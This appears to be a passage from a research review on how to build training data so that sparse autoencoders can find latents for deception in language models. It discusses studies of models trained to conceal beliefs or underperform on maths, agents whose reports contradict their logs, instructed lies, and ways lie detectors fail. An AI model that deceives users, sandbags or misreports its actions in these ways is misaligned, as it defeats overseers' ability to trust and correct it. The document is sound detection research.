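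It is not clear that any of this is specific to minds. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) compares three tasks on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, each involving an out-of-date record. In the first, the record is the belief of a character who misses a change. The other two involve no belief. In one, a photograph shows a scene that has since changed, and in the other, a Python program copies a list and then alters the original.

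Mostly the same attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) mattered in all three tasks. The researchers then took 22 heads that detect outdated beliefs. For each task, they averaged the difference in the heads' output between outdated and current records. They added each average difference to the heads' output on belief questions and measured how far the answer shifted in logits, the model's raw scores for possible next tokens. The difference from belief stories shifted the answer by 20.9 logits, the one from photographs by 23.2, and the one from code by 15.6.

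Transfer in the other direction was weaker. The difference from belief stories had 68% as much effect on photograph questions as the difference from photographs, and 36% as much effect on code questions as the difference from code. Sahin and colleagues caution that the model may have other circuits specific to belief. Still, training an SAE on false-belief stories could easily produce a latent for "this record is out of date", and web text that includes code may already supply one.

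An existing dictionary gives a hint of this. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, lists a latent for Llama 3.1 8B with the automatic label "theory of mind", from an SAE trained on the Pile with no special text. The latent fires on 0.16% of tokens, about one in 600, far more often than the frequency rule requires for a dictionary of 131,072 latents. But Neuronpedia displays no passages for this latent, so readers can't check the label there.

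#### Would an SAE learn it?

Whether adding theory-of-mind stories helps the search depends on the model and on how the stories end. In the study by Steele and colleagues, models with 3 billion parameters could not reliably work out a character's belief from what the character had seen, while models with 7 billion could. Adding such stories would help little with a model as small as the half-billion-parameter one in the refusal experiment.

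The stories also have to make the model use a character's belief. Steele and colleagues found that the model selects between belief and fact when a question requires it. An SAE trained on stories that stop after Anne has moved the marble would see few tokens where the model makes this selection. Ending each story with a question, or with an unfinished sentence about what Sally thinks, would help.

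Even then, the concept might not get a single latent. Steele and colleagues found an eight-dimensional part of the activation for a character's believed colour, and an SAE could divide it among several latents.

### What the stories leave out

Even if an SAE learns such latents from stories, they may not track a user's beliefs in conversation. All three studies concern characters in short texts. A story describes what Sally saw, but in a conversation the model has to infer the user's beliefs from questions and remarks, and it is also a participant. No experiment described here tests whether a model represents a user's beliefs the same way it represents a character's.

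*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models represent an all-knowing reader's view of a story fairly stably, but their representations of other people's beliefs change with irrelevant details of the prompt. If these representations change when a story is reworded, they may change even more between a story and a chat.

The stories usually leave out intent as well. Sally's belief is false because she was out of the room, and Anne need not have wanted to mislead her. A deceiver wants someone to hold a false belief that they may not hold yet. Some theory-of-mind material does include deception. *OmniToM* (2026) labels the context of each belief in a narrative as deceptive, temporal, counterfactual or neutral. Researchers could use these labels to find stories in which one character deliberately gives another a false belief.

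Honest teaching also involves tracking false beliefs. Before explaining that the tilt of Earth's axis causes the seasons, a good teacher considers that the student may think Earth's distance from the Sun causes them. A latent for "the listener believes something false" should fire here as it would during a fraud. The two cases differ in whether the speaker tries to correct the false belief or maintain it, and false-belief stories contain little that would teach an SAE this difference.

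*Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Aoshima, 2025) proposes a more modest use, measuring models' theory of mind to help judge whether deceptive behaviour comes from an intentional process. Belief-tracking latents could help similarly. If one is active while the model misleads someone, and changing it changes the model's output, the behaviour is less likely to be a reflex. But this use requires another way to find the deception first.

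### Seven sources of text

| Source | What it supplies | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| False-belief tests | Beliefs that differ from the facts, with known answers | Usually intent to mislead; lies by the model; users' beliefs |
| Fiction | Planned lies, omissions and half-truths, with motives | Mostly, an assistant deceiving its user; trained denial |
| Discussions of lying | The vocabulary of fraud, betrayal and secrecy | Usually the act itself, since the writer is being honest |
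| Instructed lies | False statements by an assistant that can answer correctly | Lies the model chooses by itself; usually silence and misleading truths |
| Social games | Lies, diversions and faked actions against opponents | Deceiving a user or developer outside a game; trained denial |
| Models fine-tuned to conceal | Denial or underperformance with no instruction in the prompt | Deception that arises without being trained in; sometimes any contrary belief |
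| Agent transcripts | The steps before a deception; actions that may contradict words | Enough clear cases; most lies told in ordinary conversation |

No single source covers everything, and the sources that are easiest to collect contain the least deception by a model. Web text already contains plenty of fiction and discussion of lying, so adding more of either does little to fill the gap in a dictionary trained on web text.

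Instructed lies are easy to produce and come in a chat format. Cooney and colleagues took trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then asked them again with a prompt that encouraged either lying or honesty, drawn from 64 of each kind. The motives included pressure, role-play and direct orders, and half of the lying prompts also told the model to keep up the lie if challenged.

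The weakness of such text is that every lie comes with an instruction to lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a control in which researchers inserted replies that gave no answer, true or false, and classifiers could still identify from the activations over those replies which instruction the model had received. An SAE trained on instructed lies could similarly learn a latent for being instructed to lie, which would be no use for detecting lies a model tells without being instructed to.

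In social games, the model decides what to say and when. But a game contains a lot besides deception. In Among Us, 77% of the actions that Golechha and Garriga-Alonso examined involved no speech, and some of what impostors say is true. Counting every impostor token as deceptive will greatly overestimate how much deception the text contains.

### Reading a lie and telling one

A language model's activations at a token depend only on that token and those before it. If researchers save a transcript in which a model lied and run it through the same model again with the full prompt, they get the same activations, apart from rounding. Saved transcripts therefore work as well as live generation for collecting activations. Problems arise when the model would not have written the text or when part of the context is missing.

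Researchers often write the lie themselves. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes training data in which the user asks for a fact and the researchers fill in the assistant's reply with a true or false statement, so nothing in the model caused the false statement. Just before the false word, the model was probably predicting the true one, and afterwards it is processing an error already in the text. The paper notes that probes presented as deception probes often have a training signal closer to this than to deception. If an SAE were trained on such text, its training activations would come from a model reacting to falsehoods, never from one deciding to tell them.

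The decision to deceive may come well before the lie. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) studied models acting as agents on multi-step tasks. Before the decisive step, the models' internal states already differed between runs that would end in deception and runs that would end honestly, and the difference became easier to detect as the run went on. Altering those states made the later behaviour more honest. A training mix that includes only the deceptive sentence would miss these earlier tokens, so it is better to keep whole transcripts.

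*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) lists training on text the model did not write as one known reason that deception probes fail on new data. That evidence is about probes, which learn from labels, and an SAE might be less affected. It can learn a latent from any text on which the concept is active, and a model reading a swindler's letter may activate some of the same representations it would use to write one.

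### Why the label is hard to establish

A clear advantage of written lies is that researchers know they are lies. Calling text produced by a model deceptive requires a claim about what the model believed and was trying to do. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception.

Role-play is one obstacle to identifying texts that contain deception. In an example from a widely used honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who has to answer the President about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but it also described its own posture and facial expression, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was likely to have written prompts from this benchmark, it often named AI safety researchers. If the model takes the scene for fiction, its reply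 resembles a lie told by a character in a story.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen probably changed its belief about its identity, in which case it was not lying. *The Geometry of Lies* cites a related worry, that a model could mislead people by switching to an ignorant persona, so that no persona ever says anything it believes to be false.

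A wrong answer that looks deceptive is sometimes open defiance. In another test, the user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, demanded a single letter, and said that a correct answer would help to make a bioweapon. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that this was deliberate. Anyone who recorded only the letter would have labelled this deception.

If a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, contains a plan to mislead the user, it is fairly safe to label the example deceptive. But a collection chosen this way leaves out any deception that the model doesn't spell out. Every example also includes written talk of deceiving, so an SAE could learn a latent for that talk.

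A model fine-tuned to conceal something is not necessarily lying either. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such models and found little evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. A model trained to deny knowing the user's gender may have learned only to produce the denial.

They therefore built 13 new models from two versions of Qwen and looked for the hidden belief in the models' reasoning and in other tasks. One model denied knowing the user's gender but chose feminine forms when the user asked it to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French. On unfamiliar tasks like this, the gender models acted on the hidden belief 60% of the time with the older Qwen and 78% with the newer one. The models trained to underperform at maths reasoned about doing so on 94% of unfamiliar maths questions.

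These are the best-verified examples of trained lying described here, but they include only lies that can be detected in some setting, because showing that a model holds a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection. The lies may also still resemble instructed ones, because the researchers created the models by prompting Qwen to behave in the desired way and then training it on lightly edited transcripts with the prompt removed.

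Agent transcripts offer another kind of evidence, because a model's actions can contradict what it says. If a model deletes a file and then reports that the file was never there, the log shows that the report is false. Smith and colleagues are hopeful about agentic settings, but they warn that a reflex or a misread instruction can often explain the behaviour, and that current models may not deceive strategically in these settings at all.

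Training an SAE requires no labels, so the training text can include transcripts that may or may not contain deception. If the model in a transcript is only playing a part, the SAE may learn a latent for role-play, which would help distinguish role-play from deception. Labels are essential for claiming that a particular latent represents deception, because that claim can be no more certain than the labels on the examples used to test it.

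## How a narrow deception dataset distorts the features

An SAE needs no labels, so a researcher could train one only on deception text, gathered from every source in the last section. Deception would no longer be rare, but the SAE might still not learn a usable latent for it, because an SAE learns from how activations vary across its training text. In this collection, deception may hardly vary, or may always appear with the same other characteristics of the text.

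Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025) argues that the problem is general. Decomposing a model's activations in isolation will probably find features that explain the statistics of those activations, but these may not be the features the model uses in its computations. Changing the autoencoder's training text changes the statistics but not the model, so a new latent may only describe how the dataset was put together.

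### When nearly everything is deceptive

The earlier formula makes a latent more valuable as its concept becomes more common, but it omits the decoder offset, a vector that the SAE adds to every reconstruction. The SAE can use this offset to reconstruct anything that is constant across inputs without incurring a sparsity penalty.

Suppose a concept adds a component of length *a* to the activation on a fraction *q* of tokens. With no latent for the concept, the best the offset can do is supply the average, *qa*. The error is then (1 − *q*)*a* where the concept is present and *qa* where it is absent, so the mean squared error is

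$$q(1-q)^2a^2+(1-q)q^2a^2=q(1-q)a^2.$$

The variation left for a latent to explain is 0.25*a*² when half the tokens carry the concept, but only 0.0099*a*² when 99% or 1% of them do. At 100% it is zero, because the offset already accounts for the concept.

The penalty makes this worse because a latent for deception would have to be active on nearly every token, adding to the penalty each time, while a latent for the absence of deception would fire only on the few tokens without deception. The table gives the average loss for *a* = 1 and λ = 0.1, with the best offset in each case.

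| Tokens with deception | No latent | Latent for deception | Latent for its absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.068 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| 80% | 0.160 | 0.070 | 0.019 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0010 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When deception is present on more than half the tokens, a sparse autoencoder incurs a smaller sparsity penalty if it uses a latent for honesty instead of one for deception. When deception is present on more than 95% of tokens, a latent for it does not reduce the training loss.

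These are shares of tokens, not documents. Even in a transcript full of lies, false statements take up a minority of the tokens, so a latent for false statements still contrasts with the rest of the text. The concepts that risk losing this contrast are those that persist across many tokens, such as an instruction to deceive, the role of impostor, or an intention to mislead that lasts for a whole reply.

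*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) deliberately subtracts the average activation before training and notes that the SAE then learns how the examples vary around that average instead of what they share.

Researchers can detect this problem by running the SAE on ordinary honest text. If the offset has absorbed deception, the reconstructions of honest text will all be wrong in the same direction, or a latent that rarely fired in training will fire on almost everything. Neither sign is visible in deceptive examples alone. Researchers can also look for latents that stop firing during deception, since the latent that best detected impostors in Among Us had a label about honesty.

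### When deception always has company

Suppose every deceptive example begins with a role-play prompt, and no other text does. Let deception and role-play each add a component of length 1, at right angles to each other. Two separate latents, each with a strength of 1, rebuild the sum exactly with a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A single latent pointing halfway between them, with a strength of √2, also rebuilds the sum exactly, but with a penalty of 1.41λ, so training favours it. This merged latent has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with deception alone, and steering with it would change role-play as much as deception.

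More text of the same kind does not help, because no example distinguishes the two concepts. In their theoretical analysis, Ghosh and colleagues likewise require stronger conditions for training on a sample to recover particular features one to one than for it to approach the result of training on all the data.

Examples of each concept without the other raise the loss from merging the two concepts into one latent. On a token with deception but no role-play, the merged latent can reconstruct only half of the squared length. With λ = 0.1, two separate latents have a lower loss than one merged latent once about 11% of the relevant tokens contain just one of the two concepts.

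The dataset needs both deception without role-play and honest role-play. If the researcher adds only the first, the SAE can keep the merged latent and learn a second one for the new examples. The second latent might look like a clean deception latent but not activate on role-play prompts. This resembles the absorption described earlier. *A Is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) studies that effect in latents for the first letter of a word, where the right answer is known for every token. Its results suggest that changing an SAE's width or sparsity is not enough to fix the problem.

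Even with both kinds of example, a merged latent still lowers the penalty when the two concepts occur together, so a wide SAE may learn a latent for each concept as well as the merged one. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, argues that such combinations can crowd out rarer concepts. In Till's example, an SAE has three latents for three features, two of which are common and often occur together. It may learn one latent for each common feature and one for the pair, leaving none for the rare feature. A fourth latent may not help if the common features combine in varying proportions, because the SAE can use it for the same pair in a different proportion.

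Till offers an argument rather than an experiment, and the evidence for it is mixed. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024) set out to test it, but its author later agreed with a critic that the true features in the first dataset were not the intended ones, so the SAE had not learned a combination. Till also proposes penalising latents whose directions overlap. This might discourage an SAE from keeping both a merged latent and a separate one, but it cannot split a merged latent when there is no separate one for it to overlap with.

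The number of active latents (L0) also affects merging. *Sparse but Wrong* found that BatchTopK SAEs mix correlated features when L0 is too low, and also mix features when it is too high. It concludes that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0. Its method finds the right L0 for a particular training distribution, so the old setting may not suit a new training mix.

A merged latent is fairly easy to detect with examples that separate the two concepts. In the calculation above, ignoring the penalty and encoder offset, its strength is 1.41 on deceptive role-play and 0.71 on either concept alone. If a supposed deception latent fires at about half strength on honest role-play, it has probably merged deception with role-play.

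### Splitting and masking in a grammatical task

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) gives the closest look at what narrow training does to individual latents. It uses GPT-2 Small and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier work had identified the attention heads involved and the three facts they use: the recipient's name (Mary), the repeated name (John), and which of the two comes first.

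Because these facts are known for every sentence, the researchers could build a reference dictionary. To get the direction for "the recipient is Mary", they averaged the activations over the sentences where this was true and subtracted the average over all sentences. The average over all sentences contains whatever they share, such as grammar, and the researchers compared it to an SAE's decoder offset. Three directions per activation, one for each fact, were enough to approximate the activations well and to edit any one fact.

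They then trained two groups of ReLU SAEs on the same parts of the model. The task SAEs had 1,024 latents and learned from 20,000 of these sentences. The web-text SAEs had 8,192 latents and learned from 250 million activations on OpenWebText.

Narrow training made it possible to influence the model by changing fewer latents. Swapping two to six latents in a task SAE could change which name the model treated as coming first and, to a small extent, which it treated as the recipient. The web-text SAEs often needed swaps of 32 or more latents for a noticeable effect, and gave about as much control as task SAEs whose latent directions stayed at their random starting values. But the task SAEs had two faults that more data and different settings did not remove.

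#### A slightly stronger concept hides a weaker one

In one attention head, the activations carried both the recipient's name and the repeated name, and removing either changed the model's output by a similar amount. The task SAEs often had a latent for each of the 216 recipient names, but they never had latents for more than 22 of the repeated names, even counting any latent with an F1 above 0.5.

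The repeated names stayed hidden despite the researchers' attempts to reveal them. The researchers trained on 100,000 sentences, more than the roughly 93,000 possible combinations of names and order. They also tried dictionaries of up to 8,192 latents, penalties across two orders of magnitude, and as many as 6,000 passes through the data.

The cause seems to be that the directions for recipient names were slightly longer than those for repeated names. The more of the recipient's direction the researchers subtracted from each activation before retraining the SAE, the more repeated names it found. Artificial data made of random directions with the same two lengths gave a similar result under a strict test (an F1 of at least 0.9), but the effect faded under looser tests.

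Makelov and colleagues call this occlusion. Both names occurred in every sentence, so the hidden concept was not rare. This is worrying for deception because if a claim's falsity is represented more weakly than its subject or the speaker's role, as in the earlier false-promise example, adding more false claims may not enable the autoencoder to learn a feature for it.

The result also weakens an argument in *Resurrecting the Salmon*. *Resurrecting the Salmon* argues that a domain-specific SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features its domain requires, because little structure remains in its reconstruction errors. Most of the task SAEs preserved over 80% of the model's performance on the grammatical task, measured against a baseline that replaces activations with their average. An SAE can therefore preserve most of the model's performance while lacking latents for a concept the model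 uses.

Occlusion can be detected with labelled examples of the concept. A dense probe or a difference of averages finds the concept in the activations, but no latent matches it. Subtracting the stronger concept and retraining, as the researchers did, then shows whether the stronger concept was hiding it.

#### One binary fact becomes ten or more latents

The recipient's name can come either first or second. In the same attention head, the task SAEs split this two-way distinction among ten or more latents. Each latent fired on a small set of sentences with the same name order, the sets hardly overlapped, and the researchers could find no clear meaning in them.

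Overfitting to a small dataset does not fully explain the SAE's latents for word order. SAEs trained from different random starting values, or on different sentences, produced word-order latents that were more alike than chance would predict.

An artificial example shows that splitting can lower the loss even with unlimited data. The researchers drew points in 100 dimensions from two overlapping clouds. An SAE with two latents could learn one for each cloud, but a randomly constructed SAE with 1,000 latents had a lower total loss than the best two-latent solution at every penalty they tried. The extra latents helped reconstruct each point's position within its cloud.

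A narrow dataset makes this more likely because it contains few concepts relative to the number of latents. The reference dictionary for the grammatical task needed only about 500 directions, half the number of latents in a task SAE. The researchers in the refusal experiment guessed that very narrow training would have this effect, since an SAE can use spare latents for niche combinations. For deception, the result might be dozens of latents that each cover a few scenarios. This splitting can leave fewer latents for rarer concepts, so a larger dictionary of deception latents is not necessarily more complete.

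In test results, splitting appears as a group of latents that are each usually right when they fire but miss most cases, though together they miss few. The passages on which one latent fires share nothing that distinguishes them from the passages on which the others fire.

#### How far the result extends

This result comes from one small model and one task with a handful of sentence templates. It also depends on the type of SAE. In the version that Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) published at ICLR, task SAEs with newer designs, especially TopK, edited the three facts about as well as the reference dictionary did.

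That is encouraging, but good control does not prove that each latent stands for one concept. The researchers point out that an SAE with a latent for every combination of names and order would need about 100,000 latents and could make any edit by swapping one latent for another. They guarded against this by measuring how much of the activation each edit replaced. They also set the TopK SAEs to use three latents per activation because they knew there were three facts, but nobody knows the corresponding number for deception.

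### Words that travel with lies

Text involving deception often contains characteristic words, such as "secretly" in fiction about schemers. When a model plans a lie in its chain of thought, the plan is often explicit in the text. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, a retitled version of the token-insertion study mentioned earlier, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that sparsity itself favours such words over the behaviour behind them.

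They write an activation as a stable cue plus a varied remainder:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g.$$

Here *v*₁ is the direction of a word such as "wait", which recurs in written reasoning. The vector *g* represents everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, and is spread randomly over many other directions. The dictionary is ideal, with one latent per direction.

As in the earlier formula, the best strength for each latent is the length of its component minus λ/2. If λ = 0.2, the latent for a cue of length 1 gets a strength of 0.9. If the varied part also has a total length of 1, but spread evenly over 100 directions, each direction receives 0.1 and each latent's best strength is zero. The SAE therefore keeps nearly all of the cue and none of the behaviour, although the two are equally strong and the dictionary has latents for both.

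Ma and colleagues prove a general version for random variation. With a fixed penalty, the share of the variation that the SAE preserves shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows. TopK does not avoid the problem, since by their bound an SAE that keeps 10 latents can capture on average at most about 17% of variation spread over 1,000 directions.

The argument depends on whether real behaviour looks like *g*. In the model, the cue is the only thing all examples share. If every lie also has a strong enough component along one direction for intending to mislead, the same mathematics preserves that component too. The theorem also describes how an ideal dictionary encodes an activation, not how a real one forms during training. The researchers present it as motivation for their experiments.

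In those experiments, the researchers picked the 100 latents that best separated reasoning text from general web text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. Between 45% and 90% of these latents responded to inserted tokens, and the researchers then examined 248 of those that did not.

For each latent, Gemini 3 Pro guessed what the latent detected and tried to prove that it was not reasoning. It wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate the latent, such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine in the style of someone thinking aloud. This text counted if its activation reached half of the latent's maximum on reasoning. Gemini also paraphrased passages of reasoning that had activated the latent strongly, and a paraphrase counted if its activation stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each.

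None of the 248 latents qualified as a genuine reasoning latent. Many activated on openings like "Let's break down" or on the formal phrasing of an assigned problem.

One of the SAEs was trained on chat logs and written reasoning, but it did no better than the others. Inserted tokens activated 77% of its candidates on one dataset and 59% on the other, and none of the 40 candidates that were examined further passed. The model and width also differed, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that training on the target domain does not by itself remove latents for surface wording.

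The test may be too strict. A capable model with ten attempts could probably find exceptions for latents that most people would accept. Running the procedure on latents for undisputed concepts would show how often this happens. The researchers also say that their results do not rule out latents that mix a cue with some reasoning, or reasoning spread across many latents.

A searcher can apply both tests to deception by inserting words such as "secretly" and "cover story" into honest text, and by rewriting lies so that the false claim remains but the vocabulary changes. A latent that responds to the altered honest text but not to the rewritten lies tracks wording. Such a latent might still help monitor a model that writes out its plans, but it would miss a lie told in plain language. The rewrites should also vary length and layout, because surface cues can include formatting, as the latent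 for academic formatting in the harmful-biology data showed.

### Data chosen by a theory

Any deliberate choice of deception text depends on some idea of what deception is. Suppose a researcher believes that deceiving someone always involves representing the victim's false belief. They collect stories and conversations in which one party tracks another's false belief, train an SAE, and find a latent that fires on 95% of the held-out deceptive examples. The experiment could not have found a counterexample to the theory, even though the result seems to confirm it, because the researcher never collected any deception that works by habit.

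The true detection rate could also be far from 95%. If 60% of the model's deception were habitual and the latent never fired on it, the latent would detect only 38% of all cases. Neither a larger test set nor a better SAE would reveal this if researchers still used the same theory to choose the examples.

The researcher may also use the theory later to choose which latents to examine, interpret the passages on which they fire, and dismiss odd cases as not really deception. Each step then appears to support the others.

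Makelov and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation, that they impose the facts against which they judge SAEs. They argue that their choice could have failed. The three facts came from earlier research on how the model performs the task, not from the SAEs. When they tried another natural description, using the first, second and third names in the sentence, it approximated the model's behaviour poorly. But a description that attached word order to each name worked about as well as the original, so the test could rule out a bad description without identifying a single good one.

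Training on targeted text can be fair in the same way, if the tests come from sources chosen without using the theory. The training text determines what an SAE can learn, but success can be judged on other text. The researcher in the example could train on false-belief stories, then test the latent on agent transcripts in which the model's report doesn't match the log, whether or not the model seemed to track anyone's beliefs. If the theory is right, the latent should fire on those false reports, but it may not.

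Tests like this have shown, for instance, that classifiers trained on DolusChat fail on denials of hazardous knowledge. Held-out examples from DolusChat could not have revealed that failure.

Outside tests also depend on theory, since someone has to decide which false reports are deceptive and which are mistakes. It helps if that person has not seen the latents and does not share the theory. Failure is also harder to interpret than success. If the latent does not activate on a false report, the theory may be wrong, or the training text may have lacked examples of that kind. Adding such examples and retraining can help distinguish the two explanations, but the transcripts used for this can no longer serve as an outside test.

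## Assembling the training mix

A sensible training mix is mostly ordinary text and conversation, plus a few percent deceptive text and about as much text that resembles deception but deceives nobody. The closest published example is *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025), which studies emergent misalignment, where a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour begins to behave badly in general. The researchers trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on 500 million activations from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and, separately, from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. About 70% of the text came from the Pile, 30% from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and 0.5% from two collections of misaligned text, one of insecure code and one of bad medical advice.

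The researchers used so many conversations because they expected the relevant features to belong to the model's assistant persona. The Llama dictionary had a latent for manipulation and deception in conversation and another for scams. Setting these and eight other latents to zero significantly lowered the rate of misaligned answers.

The misaligned text may not have mattered, however. For one layer of Llama, the researchers trained three more SAEs: one without the misaligned text, one on conversations alone and one on the Pile alone. The Pile-only SAE had substantially fewer relevant latents, but conversations worked well without any misaligned text. The researchers are not confident in this result, which rests on one SAE per mix. Still, it suggests adding conversations first and targeted text second, and training a comparison SAE to check whether the targeted text helps.

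### What other SAEs learned from

Most other large releases used general text. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's first release. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers mainly base models from the Qwen family, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) covers the chat versions of Qwen3. *Less is Enough* (2026) used a much smaller set of about 711,000 queries from collections of instructions and chats.

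| SAEs | Models | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2, mostly base | Text like Gemma's pretraining data |
| *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* | GPT-4o base | Text like GPT-4o's pretraining data |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, mostly base | Qwen's pretraining data |
| *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* | Qwen3, chat versions | FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) |
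| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, base and chat | Pretraining text, then chats for the chat versions |
| Der and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
| Cho and colleagues | Several base models | The model's own output |

The GPT-4o SAE learned persona latents without targeted text, but it was much wider than the misaligned-persona SAEs and was trained on 136 billion tokens, about 270 times as many. Few searchers have the resources to train at that scale, and improving the mix requires fewer.

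### Model, layer and format

An SAE works on one layer of one model, so choosing the model and layer comes first. Comparing layers takes little compute with dense probes trained on a small set of lies and honest answers. Work on related concepts suggests using the middle layers. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) compared latents before and after misaligned fine-tuning in four models. The latents that changed mostly concerned the structure of the prompt in early layers and the structure of the output in late layers. Categories such as manipulation were clearest in the middle layers.

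For a chat model, the training text needs to include the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. The tokens just before a reply hold a lot of information about it, which is why the misaligned-persona researchers read activations at the last token before the reply.

Released SAEs are usually trained without some tokens. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the two Gemma Scope releases and Llama Scope exclude the tokens that start, end or pad a text, while Qwen-Scope drops unusually large activations, with no threshold specified. Such activations can dominate the squared error, so excluding them makes sense. But some chat models use the same token to end a turn and to end a text, so a filter copied from another release could accidentally remove turn markers. In the refusal experiment, the most useful latents fired on those markers.

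Truncating long transcripts raises a similar problem. *Less is Enough* removed the end of long queries but the beginning of response pairs, because the two responses differ only in the last turn. In a deception transcript, the end may contain the lie and the beginning may contain the reason for it, so it is better to choose transcripts that fit within the length limit.

### Ordinary text and conversations

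Broad text should make up the largest part of the mix. The SAE learns grammar and common subjects from it, and without it can lose much of its ability to reconstruct ordinary activations, as happened with the United Nations debates. Random sampling is safer than farthest-point sampling for choosing this text, because farthest-point sampling favours large activations. The broad text should include fiction, which is a good source of human lies. FineWeb-Edu probably contains less fiction than unfiltered web text because it selects pages for their educational value.

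Conversations come next, ideally with replies from the model under study. For the chat version of Gemma 2, the first Gemma Scope release used pretraining text formatted as user prompts, with no replies from the model. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind later trained SAEs on the model's own replies. Classifiers built on a few latents then detected harmful requests better, closing about half of their gap to dense probes. Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025, also uses the model's own replies, to user prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and another open collection.

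A model's own output is too narrow to replace the broad text. Cho and colleagues generated training text by prompting each model with only the start-of-text token. Gemma 2B wrote 121 million tokens this way, but the first tokens of those texts covered only 0.4% of its vocabulary. In five of seven models, however, the method reduced the number of latents that fired on more than a tenth of random token sequences. Firing that often is a sign that a latent does not represent anything specific.

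### Deception text from several sources

The targeted text should supply what the broad text lacks, mainly examples of an assistant deceiving. Instructed lies and agent transcripts work well together because the transcripts add deception that the assistant wasn't told to produce.

Text included for its deceptive examples needs to make up only a few percent of the mix if deception is reasonably common in it. A much larger share would displace general text and could let the decoder offset absorb whatever the deceptive examples have in common.

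*Qwen-Scope* chose a set of safety-related latents and tracked how many were covered as more examples were added from each category. A researcher can use the same measurement to judge when a source is adding little new. If the coverage curve for instructed lies flattens after 2,000 examples, the next 2,000 should probably come from another source. The measurement only counts latents that an existing dictionary already has, so a flat curve does not prove that the source contains nothing new. Retrieval from a small seed, described earlier, can extend a source that is too small.

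### Matched controls

Matched controls are texts that share something with the deceptive examples but involve no deception. They make the SAE less likely to merge deception with whatever usually accompanies it.

| Control | Example | What a "deception" latent might represent without it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answers to the same prompts | The model tells the truth despite an instruction to lie | The instruction or the topic |
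| Theory of mind without deception | A tutor corrects a student's mistake about the seasons | Someone else's false belief |
| Role-play without lying | The model plays an honest doctor | Role-play |
| Sincere error | The model gives a wrong date that it learned | Any false statement |
| Handling deceptive text | The model counts the words in a fraudulent letter | The vocabulary of fraud |

The last control is adapted from Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who made harmful-looking requests harmless by asking the model only to count the words in them or put them in capitals.

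Role-play needs particular care because someone who looked only at which latents grew stronger could easily mistake a role-play latent for one about manipulation. In all four models studied in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, misaligned fine-tuning strengthened latents for role-play along with those for manipulation, sarcasm and jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's restrictions).

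Sincere errors are the hardest controls to collect, because the researcher has to know that the model believes what it says. Good candidates are wrong answers that the model consistently gives under neutral prompts, where it has no reason to mislead.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* shows one way to pair honest answers with wrong ones. For each of eight subjects, the researchers had GPT-4o write about 6,000 user questions, each with a correct answer, a subtly wrong one and an obviously wrong one. The obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, such as telling people never to see a doctor. An SAE trained on them might learn a latent for absurdity instead of one for misleading advice. The subtly wrong answers are a better match for the correct ones, though they are still falsehoods the model was instructed to write.

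Controls should come from the same process as the deceptive text, with the same layout and similar lengths. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues took harmful prompts from one collection and harmless ones from another. By looking at which latents their classifiers used, they found that the two sets differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether prompts ended in brackets. A small trial SAE can expose similar problems. If the latents that best separate lies from controls respond to formatting, fixing the text at that stage avoids repeating the full training run.

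Equal amounts of deceptive text and controls are a reasonable default. This leaves a wide margin above the 11% from the earlier calculation, which makes sense because real text is messier than in that calculation.

### Deception types kept for testing

Before collecting any training text, the researcher should choose whole types of deception to exclude from it, rather than only withholding random examples. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained their classifiers with four kinds of jailbreak and tested them with two others, on prompts from different collections. Classifiers that used about 20 latents did well on new examples of the familiar kinds but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, a weakness that a random split would have hidden.

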